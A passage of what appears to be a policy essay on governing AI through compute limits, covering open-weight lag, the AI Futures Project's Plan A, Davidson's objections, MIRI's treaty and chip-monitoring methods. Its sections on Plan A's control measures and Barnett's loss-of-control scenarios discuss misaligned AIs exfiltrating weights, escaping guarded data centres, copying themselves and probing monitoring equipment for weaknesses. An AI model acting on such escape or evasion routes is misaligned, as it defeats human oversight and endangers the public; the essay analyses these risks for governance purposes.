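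The extra cost limits ordinary use more than it limits misuse. A company with millions of customers cannot easily pay 100 times more per answer, but someone who needs only one working attack may be willing to. In the debate with Scher, Shah conceded that the tasks models could then do cost so little in absolute terms that the cost would hardly matter if those tasks were catastrophically risky. He thought cost would still matter for harder tasks at the edge of what models can do. Barnett notes that if dangerous results take a very large amount of inference, they may be feasible only on big clusters, which governments could already be monitoring.

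Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the AI Act's wording on cumulative training compute would have to be read very broadly to cover reasoning models. Legislators and officials have since addressed part of the problem by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning. Neither the European nor the American thresholds yet count the compute a model uses to reason after release. Aguirre's limit on computing rate is one of the few proposals that would restrict it.

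Tools raise capability in a way that no FLOP count describes well. A language model that can search the web, run code and keep notes can finish jobs that it fails at in a chat window. Several models can also split a job. A regulator who had measured just one of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have learned little about what the group could do.

| Source of gain | Evidence on its size | How the rules treat it |
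|---|---|---|
| Distillation | About 97% of the teacher's performance for 3% of the compute, in one early case | Developers usually count only the student; Aguirre would add the teacher |
| Training to reason | About 10× on science and mathematics tests | European and state laws count the compute but not the improvement |
| Adapting someone else's model | Varies with the model and task | State laws seem to leave out most companies that do it |
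| Longer inference | Perhaps 10× more per answer for 10 to 100× less training | Present thresholds ignore it; Aguirre would cap the rate |
| Tools and groups of agents | No settled measure in FLOP | Present thresholds ignore them |

The European Commission can deal with some of these cases by designating a model below its threshold. But the AI Act regulates models, and Caputo thinks that category already fits poorly when the danger comes from a larger system built around a model.

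### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed frontier models and open-weight ones is a more direct measure of how capability spreads. Epoch AI put it at about four months in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both figures are well below one year, the upper limit given in the 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

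This is much faster than the catch-up formula gives for a developer at 10^24 FLOP, mainly because nobody limits open-weight developers to that amount. The DeepSeek model in Shah's forecast used nearly four times as much, though it stayed below the European trigger. Other open-weight models exceed one or more of the legal lines. The lag therefore shows how quickly frontier abilities become available to download under present rules. It is weaker evidence about what developers could do if a government capped their compute at a fixed amount.

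Benchmarks may also make the followers look closer than they are. Shah pointed out that later models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Comparisons of released models also measure the lag from too late a date, because a leading company has its own model for weeks or months before the public does.

These reservations don't change much for policy on open weights, since even a one-year lag would leave governments little time to prepare. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run, and that the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive.

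### Can defenders stay ahead?

Supporters of a trigger reply that the frontier advances too. By the time a dangerous ability reaches models below the compute line, they argue, governments and security companies will have better models and can use them to find and fix software flaws first.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the frontier is at 5×10^26 FLOP and efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers who must stay at 10^24 FLOP are 3.5 years behind. A year later, if the compute trend continues, the frontier is at 2.5×10^27 FLOP and their lag has grown to 4.4 years.

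The scale that Ho and colleagues built gives a similar result. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year, while better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year at constant compute. A developer with fixed compute would still have made a little over half of the frontier's progress. At 0.3 points a year, going from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's would take about three and a half years.

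Developers below a fixed compute line fall further behind the frontier, but their models still pass one absolute level of danger after another. How much the frontier's lead helps depends on what defenders can do with it.

The lead helps a lot in cybersecurity. A software company can use the stronger model to search its own code and release a fix before attackers have a model that finds the same flaw. But a hospital that installs updates twice a year may still be exposed when a four-month lead runs out. The lead helps less in biology. A better model might help design a vaccine, but clinical trials and manufacturing take time, and the weaker model is already capable enough to help an attacker.

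Also, only those with access to the stronger model have the lead. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was open only to certain American organisations, so a foreign hospital had to rely on the filtered version or on whatever the American users chose to fix and share.

A halt at the frontier that does not bind the followers lets them close the gap entirely. If every leading company had joined OpenAI's pause of September 2026 while open-weight developers continued at their usual pace, the followers would have caught up in roughly four months. A global ceiling avoids this by binding everyone, but it also leaves defenders with old models while new ones below the ceiling improve. MIRI proposes restricting the research that would improve those newer models, and Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind.

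AI that can do AI research would change the calculation most. Barnett argues that such a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, with no large training run to detect. The yearly gain g would then depend on who had the model and how many copies they could run. If its weights leaked, developers below the line could use it to catch up faster, and a defender's estimate of the time remaining would immediately be out of date.

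## Letting deployment grow while capability is held

A government that worries more about what AI can do than about how much of it people use could cap capability and let the number of copies grow. No country does this yet. The most detailed design is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while the world builds vastly more chips and robots than it has now.

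Plan A changes the usual two-tier arrangement. Nearly every AI chip in the world ends up in the capped tier, under inspection, but people are free to choose how they use the permitted models and how many copies they run.

### A deal between rivals

Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors at an ever faster pace. In the scenario, the American government sees this coming in the late 2020s but thinks China would overtake it if it slowed down alone, so it proposes joint regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose writer contributed to the scenario, argues that China could plausibly accept because its leaders share some of the same fears and an enforced tie would suit a country that is behind.

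Neither government trusts the other, so they jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI companies keep training and selling models in these data centres, below a ceiling on capability. From the early 2030s, both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.

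One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would keep their role in such a deal. The reader argued that a president who thought superintelligence was near and dangerous would probably take over the companies, while one who did not would have no reason to negotiate with China. This is a good objection to the scenario's politics but a weaker one to its design, since a nationalised industry could accept the same inspections.

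Plan A has a deadline because delay is also dangerous. Arms control agreements tend to end. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that the hidden 1.5% of chips could also produce an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training will eventually fit on clusters too small to find.

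### Public research and slower software

Plan A requires AI companies to publish their research. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this covers the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques in frontier training centres, while data centres that serve customers stay private. Companies may study new algorithms, but the Consortium, the group of participating countries, decides which ones are too dangerous to use. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main way to decide what the rules should be.

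The AI Futures Project argues that publishing algorithms would slow their development, because secret algorithms are an AI company's main advantage over its competitors. If every competitor can copy a discovery immediately, a company gains little by racing to make it. Openness also lets companies in many countries reach the frontier, so no single group gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

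A reader in the AI Futures Project's launch thread expected the opposite effect, because AI has advanced largely through researchers sharing their ideas. Google's researchers published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. The reader feared that someone would publish a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict advanced work to researchers with security clearance, as governments do with nuclear weapons. Another participant replied that the American and Chinese governments would then both know the method, and either could run it in secret. One of the scenario's authors added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases.

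Openness probably speeds up research, other things being equal. This does less harm if most new methods work only on huge clusters, which the deal controls. A participant in the thread estimated that around 90% of algorithmic progress is of this kind, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a similar pattern for methods up to 2023. The remaining methods are the main concern because a method that works on small machines can't be withdrawn once it is public.

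With software progress slowed, most capability gains come from larger training runs, which depend on chips, and chips are easier to guard than ideas. More compute also lets developers use large models that reason in readable text, where they might otherwise use smaller ones that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, accepts in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that, for this reason, growth through compute is probably safer than growth through software.

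### The pause at expert level

Around 2035, AI in the scenario matches top human experts at almost all tasks, and the participating countries nearly stop raising the limit on AI capability, but use keeps growing. Millions and then billions of copies work on medicine, forecasting and other problems, with a large share working on alignment.

These AIs may be misaligned, so Plan A relies on control, meaning precautions that should work even if a model tries to cause harm. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers deliberately build misaligned models in closed conditions to study their behaviour. Governments prepare to bargain with any AI that escapes.

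Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of this would hold a true superintelligence. This might not hold an expert-level AI either, since OpenAI could not keep even the agents that attacked Hugging Face isolated from one another. Plan A's data centres would be much better guarded, but the AIs inside them would also be much more capable. Bargaining has a timing problem as well. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable commentary, points out that people in the scenario make deals with misaligned AIs in 2035, two years before they have reliable lie detectors for AIs.

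In the scenario, if the alignment research succeeds, governments give aligned AIs the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, in about 2040. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten describes that date as a storytelling choice and supports waiting until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure.

### Permits for robots and chips

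In the scenario, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, even though AI capability barely rises. *Plan A by AI 2040* considers growth of 30 to 60% a year more likely, which would still be far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

Growth this fast could restart the arms race. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3). The countries in the deal therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones and cap growth in robot and chip production at fourfold a year.

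The supply of permits sets the total, and the market determines which firms get them. In 2032, a robot permit costs around $200,000. If all 80 million robots allowed in America that year needed one, the permits would be worth $16 trillion.

These limits are extremely loose by present standards. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, the American limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents would allow about 5×10^24 operations per second, five times what MIRI's treaty would allow for an entire training run. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of precision gear parts currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times what factories make now. From there, production would have to quadruple each year for more than three and a half years to reach 80 million a year. Robot production as a whole now doubles about every three years,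 so the cap would restrain nobody until AI had transformed manufacturing.

*Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-capita limit would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. Both would have to agree on what counts as a robot. The commentary suggests leaving the cap out of the main deal for a year or two. It also raises the concern that 2032 is late for a measure partly meant to reduce the harm to workers, since it predicts a large shock to jobs by about 2031 without regulation.

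Citizens receive part of the new wealth as a dividend, though accounts of the scenario differ on the amount. *Plan A by AI 2040* mentions $45,000 in 2032. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the payment starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and, because it is tied to compute production, grows to $1.6 million by 2035.

### Moving compute from research to use

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has a much narrower proposal that could start without a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. IFP considers "pacing" too vague to be a policy and tries to define it precisely.

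Under IFP's version, experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it reasons to move staff and chips out of that research. The company could use them instead to serve customers, build new applications, or work on safety and society's defences. Capability might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP aims to avoid something like a daily repeat of the jump in cyber ability that came with Anthropic's first Mythos model.

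IFP does not think present automation justifies any of this. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to write guidelines in advance, because a frightened government without a plan might do something cruder, such as banning new data centres. The evidence it reviews is mixed. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that capability began growing faster with the Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent figures showed no acceleration as of August 2026. A simple forecast by METR predicts that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032.

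The proposal is attractive because little would be lost if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. But it would be difficult to enforce, since AI agents that do research run on inference compute just as chatbots do. A regulator who saw a company move 80,000 chips from training to inference could not tell from that alone whether the chips were being used to help hospitals or to design the next model. Inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on, and the company could quickly switch the chips back to training.

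Plan A and IFP also take nearly opposite approaches to the balance between the United States and China. Under Plan A, China almost catches up, so that both sides have a stake in the deal. IFP recommends tighter controls on chip exports to extend the American lead and give the United States more time and leverage. It acknowledges that limits enforced only in the United States might put American companies at a disadvantage.

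### Cap-and-trade to save computation

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, also propose tradable permits for AI, but their aim is efficiency. They want to reduce emissions from data centres and help universities and small companies compete with firms that can spend billions on chips. They model their scheme on the market in pollution permits. A regulator hands out allowances, an efficient company can sell the ones it doesn't need, and a company that exceeds its allowances faces a heavy penalty.

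A regulator can base free allowances on past use, a method called grandfathering:

A = γ × H

A company receives allowances equal to γH, where H is its historical use and γ is a fraction below one. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering ChatGPT's prompts takes OpenAI around 10^27 FLOP a year. If a regulator applied this rule to compute with γ at 0.9, OpenAI would receive allowances for 9×10^26 FLOP and would have to cut its use by the other 10^26 or buy allowances from someone else.

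Existing pollution markets more commonly use benchmarking, which bases a company's allowance on its current output and a standard for how efficiently it should produce. A steelmaker that doubles its output gets roughly twice the allowance. A benchmark for AI would push companies to use less compute per answer but would not limit the number of answers, so deployment could grow indefinitely.

An incentive for efficiency works against a ceiling on capability. Bornstein and Bedi's best example is DeepSeek, whose engineers had limited access to American chips and responded by matching frontier models at a fraction of the cost. That makes AI cheaper and cleaner, but it undermines a government that relies on scarce compute to limit capability. Plan A's chip permits would create the same pressure, so they make sense only alongside its controls on algorithms. Bornstein and Bedi argue that their scheme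 would help safety in a different way, by leaving less power with a handful of companies.

### The dry tinder objection

Davidson's main complaint is that Plan A stops software just short of an intelligence explosion and then accumulates the hardware that would drive one. He compares the chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city while a fire waits at the gates. The deal slows software from about 2030, but by his reading of the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, its former members could use those chips for AI research.

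He takes the next step from the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of K:

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ K)

When K is 100, the speed-up is 5², or 25. When K is 10,000, it is 5⁴, or 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

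The result depends heavily on the factor of five, as the table shows for an explosion that would originally have taken a year.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | Duration with 100 times the compute | Duration with 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3× | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5× | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 10× | 4 days | 53 minutes |

The compute forecast matters less. Davidson assumes that the stock of compute grows by 0.2 powers of ten a year after 2033, the middle of the plan's range of 0.1 to 0.3. An explosion in 2040 would take about 37 hours at the low end of that range and about 5 hours at the high end.

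Dividing the chips among several countries would not help much either. The American share would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, but the total stock would be 10,000 times larger, so the United States would have about 4,400 times what it had before the deal. By the same formula, an explosion using only American compute would take about 25 hours.

Fourteen hours is probably too short, because it assumes that the factor of five stays constant across four powers of ten, which is a long extrapolation. Researchers have to wait for one experiment before they can design the next, and at some point extra chips stop making an experiment finish sooner. But even if the factor were two, governments would have only about three weeks to understand the danger and agree on a response.

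Compute is only part of the overhang. Since research is public, every company would know the methods the Consortium had banned, and one that broke the deal could start using them immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough chips for a dangerous project. A government that feared one of them was about to cheat would be tempted to cheat first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson observes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if the original risk was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the deal could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

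A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let d be the risk of catastrophe without a deal, r the risk if the deal lasts, q the risk if it breaks down, and b the chance that it breaks down. The deal reduces the overall risk if:

(1 − b)r + bq < d, or b < (d − r)/(q − r)

These examples assume an illustrative r of 2%. If d is 10% and a breakdown raises the risk to 50%, the deal is worth having only if its chance of breaking down is below about 17%. If d is 60% and a breakdown raises the risk to 90%, that threshold rises to about 66%. People who are optimistic about AI therefore need much more confidence that the deal will hold than pessimists do. The history of arms control does not obviously justify that much confidence.

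### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The AI Futures Project calls its answer to this problem mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need a regular encrypted message from the rival country to keep working. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

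The threat does not cover the chips that each country keeps in "cold storage", a reserve equal to what it had before the deal. If all other chips were destroyed, the world would return to roughly its old level of compute. That would remove most of the danger from the compute added since the deal, if the threat worked.

Davidson doubts that a country would notice cheating in time. If an intelligence explosion takes a week, an inspection that takes several days is nearly useless. The cheating side could also copy its new models and methods out of the data centres before they were bombed, and restart elsewhere with a large lead. It would have millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that developers worldwide train AIs to refuse that task, but admits this is awkward because the people who maintain the equipment need to study its weaknesses.

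Destroying the chips quickly is also hard, because a country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown system and prepare to fly in troops to defend its data centres. Banning its military from the area around the data centres would help. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe might cheat together.

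His greatest worry is that a country would see the cheating, have the means to respond, and decide not to. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from attacking, whereas Plan A needs a country to attack knowing that the other will probably destroy its data centres in return. If the United States cheats, China can retaliate and lose its own data centres, or keep them and join the race. Retaliating would even weaken China's relative position, because only the cold-storage reserves would be left, and its compute would drop from about half of America's to about a tenth.

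The attacker would also have to destroy more than data centres, because a country that kept its chip factories and billions of robots could rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s, these targets would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls, and the pressure against destruction on this scale would be far greater. A dividend tied to compute would add to that pressure, since every citizen's income would depend on the targets.

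His suggested fix is to hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the overhang grows. They would bomb the data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's industry. It would also give AIs control of major weapons before 2040, whereas Plan A postpones that step until researchers have solved alignment.

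*Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful about enforcement. It expects AI to get much better at monitoring the deal over time, and argues that reliable lie detection for humans would make cheating very hard, because a leader who refused the test would need a good excuse. These tools would help mostly in the later years. They would be weakest at the start, though the overhang would also be smallest then.

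Davidson also worries about China, which Plan A would bring close to the American level in both compute and algorithms. If the deal then broke down, China would be much more likely to win the race. Even if all the new compute were destroyed, China would keep what it had learned. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory could lead to a single global dictatorship. He does not think this rules out Plan A, because he expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

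### Whether speed is the main danger

*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether a faster explosion is necessarily more dangerous. It expects the risk to depend largely on how well people understand alignment when the explosion begins. Each year of the deal should add to that understanding, so a fast explosion in 2038 might be safer than a slow one in 2030. The people and AIs involved would also have some control over the speed and could go slower than the chips allow.

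This reply is partly convincing. Davidson's arithmetic gives the shortest time an explosion could take, and a careful project might take much longer. But if the deal broke down, it would probably be because somebody had decided to race, and a project that fears losing within days has little reason to be careful. Better alignment methods would help only if the project took the time to use them. Speed would matter much more if those methods still needed months of testing than if they had become routine by then.

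### Growing software instead of hardware

Davidson's alternative reverses the plan by having governments ban new chip factories and data centres while letting capability rise slowly through better software. Countries would build up far less computing power that could fuel a rapid rise in capability, so they would find it easier to pause again when they needed to.

The disadvantage is that better algorithms, unlike data centres, can leak to secret projects. Davidson would respond with tighter security, algorithms that need a lot of compute, and software fitted so closely to the legitimate projects' chips that it runs badly on others. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* lends some support to relying on compute-hungry algorithms. It agrees that they have been very important, and warns that people may mistake one method's growing advantage at larger scales for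 a series of new discoveries. If they are making that mistake, software progress would slow considerably once compute stopped growing.

Developers would probably also have to use neuralese earlier, while their models were less capable and less able to help with safety. Davidson thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align models that use neuralese, but he accepts that the plan's preference for readable reasoning is a serious advantage.

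He leans towards starting with software mainly because it keeps more options open. If the approach goes badly, governments can allow more chips later. If they start with hardware and find that they cannot monitor or destroy it reliably, they would have to scrap enormously valuable data centres, which they would be very reluctant to do. That is a good argument, but starting with software can also be irreversible, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous algorithm from the people who have learned it.

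The AI Futures Project does not dismiss this option. In the launch thread for its scenario, one person who had worked on it suggested letting algorithms advance while heavily restricting the supply of compute, which they thought might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. An author replied that this was one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

### Stopping almost everything

The scenario includes another alternative, Plan S, which is a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. AI research becomes illegal in all the major countries and as disreputable as human cloning, which slows progress at least tenfold. One author wrote in the AI Futures Project's launch thread that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

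*Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that a taboo would be enough. It expects a tenfold slowdown to require intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance, because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be less clear than it is for cloning. There may be only a short period when AI can enforce the ban before it becomes too dangerous for the ban to help. The commentary also expects Plan S to be less politically stable, since people would miss out on most of the growth and on the dividend.

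Plan S is close to what MIRI wants, and MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how a halt should end. MIRI would wait for progress on alignment, for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project expects any such agreement to collapse before then, so it wants to use the time to build AIs that people can trust to enforce the peace. Plan A's schedule fails if alignment takes 50 years, and MIRI's probably fails if treaties of this kind last only 15.

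The AI Futures Project and MIRI also disagree about who should do the safety research. Plan A has billions of expert-level AIs working on alignment under guard, which could amount to tens of billions of researcher-years. MIRI rejects this as too risky, and its treaty would prohibit the training runs most likely to produce such AIs. The AI Futures Project can answer that human researchers may never solve the problem by studying weak models. But people would have to be able to tell when the AIs' work is good, because a plausible but subtly wrong proof of safety would be more dangerous than no proof.

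One participant in the launch thread favoured a long halt and wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent. They thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and that smarter people would have options nobody can see now. The author who replied thought raising the whole population's intelligence that much was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. A small group might be enhanced sooner, but the author warned that some of them could use their abilities to race towards superintelligence.

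## Monitoring the capped tier as hardware spreads

Plan A and the MIRI treaty both depend on inspectors who can find most of the world's AI chips and check whether their owners are using them for permitted work. Officials could count new chips fairly easily, but nobody has yet shown that inspectors can tell what an owner determined to cheat is running.

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, also worries that governments may decide in a few years to restrain AI and find that they no longer can, because chips, training methods and models have spread too far. Unsupervised growth would cause much of the damage to the capped tier.

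### From the factory to the data centre

A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and inspectors there could record each chip as it leaves. The factories depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Barnett wants governments to keep production concentrated by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment. He thinks a simpler way of making advanced chips is unlikely to emerge soon, since new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature.

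Chips already sold are harder to count. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and a state that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. The number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. If the world had, say, 20 million chips and inspectors missed 1.5% of them, as the AI Futures Project expects, the missing 300,000 would be several times what a frontier training run needs.

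Each government must also convince its rivals that it is hiding nothing, which is difficult if it won't let foreigners into its military data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This is encouraging, though servers are easier to hide than missile silos. Satellite images, electricity records and supply-chain paperwork could help where inspectors cannot go.

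Governments already track some AI hardware. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires exporters of certain chips to China to certify that the buyer has adequate security procedures and that an independent American laboratory tests the chips' performance. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

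Barnett would go further and require new chips to prove their location securely in order to work. He would also have chipmakers sell fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres. A university, for example, would still have access to computing power but could no longer own the machines.

### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether the owner is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones for monitoring are these:

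| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Type of chip, hours used, power and network traffic | Usable now | They miss privately owned chips and customers who use several providers |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the owner cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
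| Customer identity checks | Who is renting large amounts of compute, and who owns that company | Near-term | Providers do not coordinate with one another |
| Power monitoring | That a large computing site exists and is busy | Usable now for rough detection | It cannot separate AI training from, for example, climate modelling |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research | No working prototype |

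Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but when training jobs are rare, most of the jobs flagged at that accuracy can be false positives. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others. It will correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Inspectors could follow up all 68, but they would then have to establish which of the 19 broke the rules, and a dishonest owner would try to keep its training jobs from being flagged.

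A meter on the chip would measure computation more directly. In one design, thousands of small security blocks each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, so space is not an obstacle. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure and might slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. Ansari considers this the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

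Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to enter use. A project started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034. The checks that a treaty between rivals needs most, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are also the least mature.

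He argues that the hardware only has to show inspectors when someone has tampered with it, rather than be tamper-proof, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting interference. This standard is more realistic, but, as with Plan A's inspections, it works only if the evidence reaches inspectors in time for them to act.

Governments that do not trust the meters have cruder options. They could let foreign inspectors see every job, which would expose trade secrets, or switch off the chips and let the inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Checking for power is reliable, but the shutdown would stop hospitals and businesses from using the permitted models.

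### Small clusters and linked sites

Distributed training means training one model on chips at several sites. Developers normally keep the chips together because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data as the model learns. Newer methods reduce that traffic, and both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish them. If the methods become good enough, clusters that are individually too small for inspectors to monitor could together train a prohibited model.

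The possible responses Barnett lists include limiting the memory in an unmonitored cluster, reducing the maximum size of such a cluster (MIRI's limit is 16 chips), and having internet providers or intelligence agencies help find suspicious traffic. Reducing the maximum size would subject more ordinary owners to inspection, and capable adversaries might disguise the traffic.

Decentralised training of frontier models is still some way off. The largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and it used specialised AI chips. But decentralised training could undermine a low compute ceiling long before a high one. If the frontier is at 5×10^26 FLOP, 0.1% of it is 5×10^23, which is half of MIRI's ceiling and fifty times the level at which MIRI would require approval.

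These problems also make each other worse. Untracked chips give a secret project more hardware to link together, while efficiency gains reduce the number of chips it needs.

### Why a failure at training is hard to repair

A frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors trying to prevent training can therefore concentrate on very large sites. If a model is trained anyway, inspectors who want to stop anyone from using it have to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy. The 300,000 missing chips in the earlier example would be hard to combine into one secret training run, but in groups of eight they could run 37,500 copies.

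Even if a government destroyed every copy of a model, it could not prove that it had, because developers keep many instances on different chips during training and save further copies as they go. The developer's own staff could also take a copy much more easily than an outsider could. Barnett concludes that officials should start monitoring a developer's inference as soon as a catastrophically dangerous model exists, and he warns that copies of the weights may already be elsewhere by then.

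Public release is worse, because thousands of people may download the model. The worst case is a model that can obtain computing power and copy itself without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown as responses to such a system, but doubts even those would be enough.

His broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help someone build a harmful successor, or that someone could modify to do so. He assumes no existing model qualifies, so people could keep using today's systems. That assumption may not hold for long, since Mythos 5.1 already speeds up some AI research.

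Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them:

- Reversible: owners defeat the monitoring of their chips, AI companies gain too much political influence, states refuse inspections, or threats against violators are not credible.
- Difficult to reverse: governments lose track of existing chips or new production, distributed training improves, restrictions on research fail, society comes to depend on AI, or geopolitical changes make agreement harder.
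- Almost impossible to reverse: algorithms improve, developers find much more efficient approaches or ways to gain dangerous abilities from inference, or someone creates or releases a catastrophically dangerous or autonomous model.

These are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but the general pattern is convincing. A government can reverse a decision about inspections, but it can't make people forget an algorithm. Chips are less certain. Barnett rates lost chips as difficult to recover, but also writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Old chips wear out and fall behind new ones, which gives a government that controls production some chance to recover.

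He thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. On its own, that argument could justify almost any restriction. It is more persuasive as a case for the steps he proposes now, such as chip tracking, research on monitoring and mandatory reports from developers, because they cost relatively little and do not stop anyone from building AI.

### The November 2026 chip rule

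An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tests part of this system. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026).

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in places such as Malaysia. BIS had advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November, and a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In April it had put the overall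 share at more than a third, so these figures are rough.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. The covered companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or another country under an American arms embargo. The agency calculates TPP for each chip:

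TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

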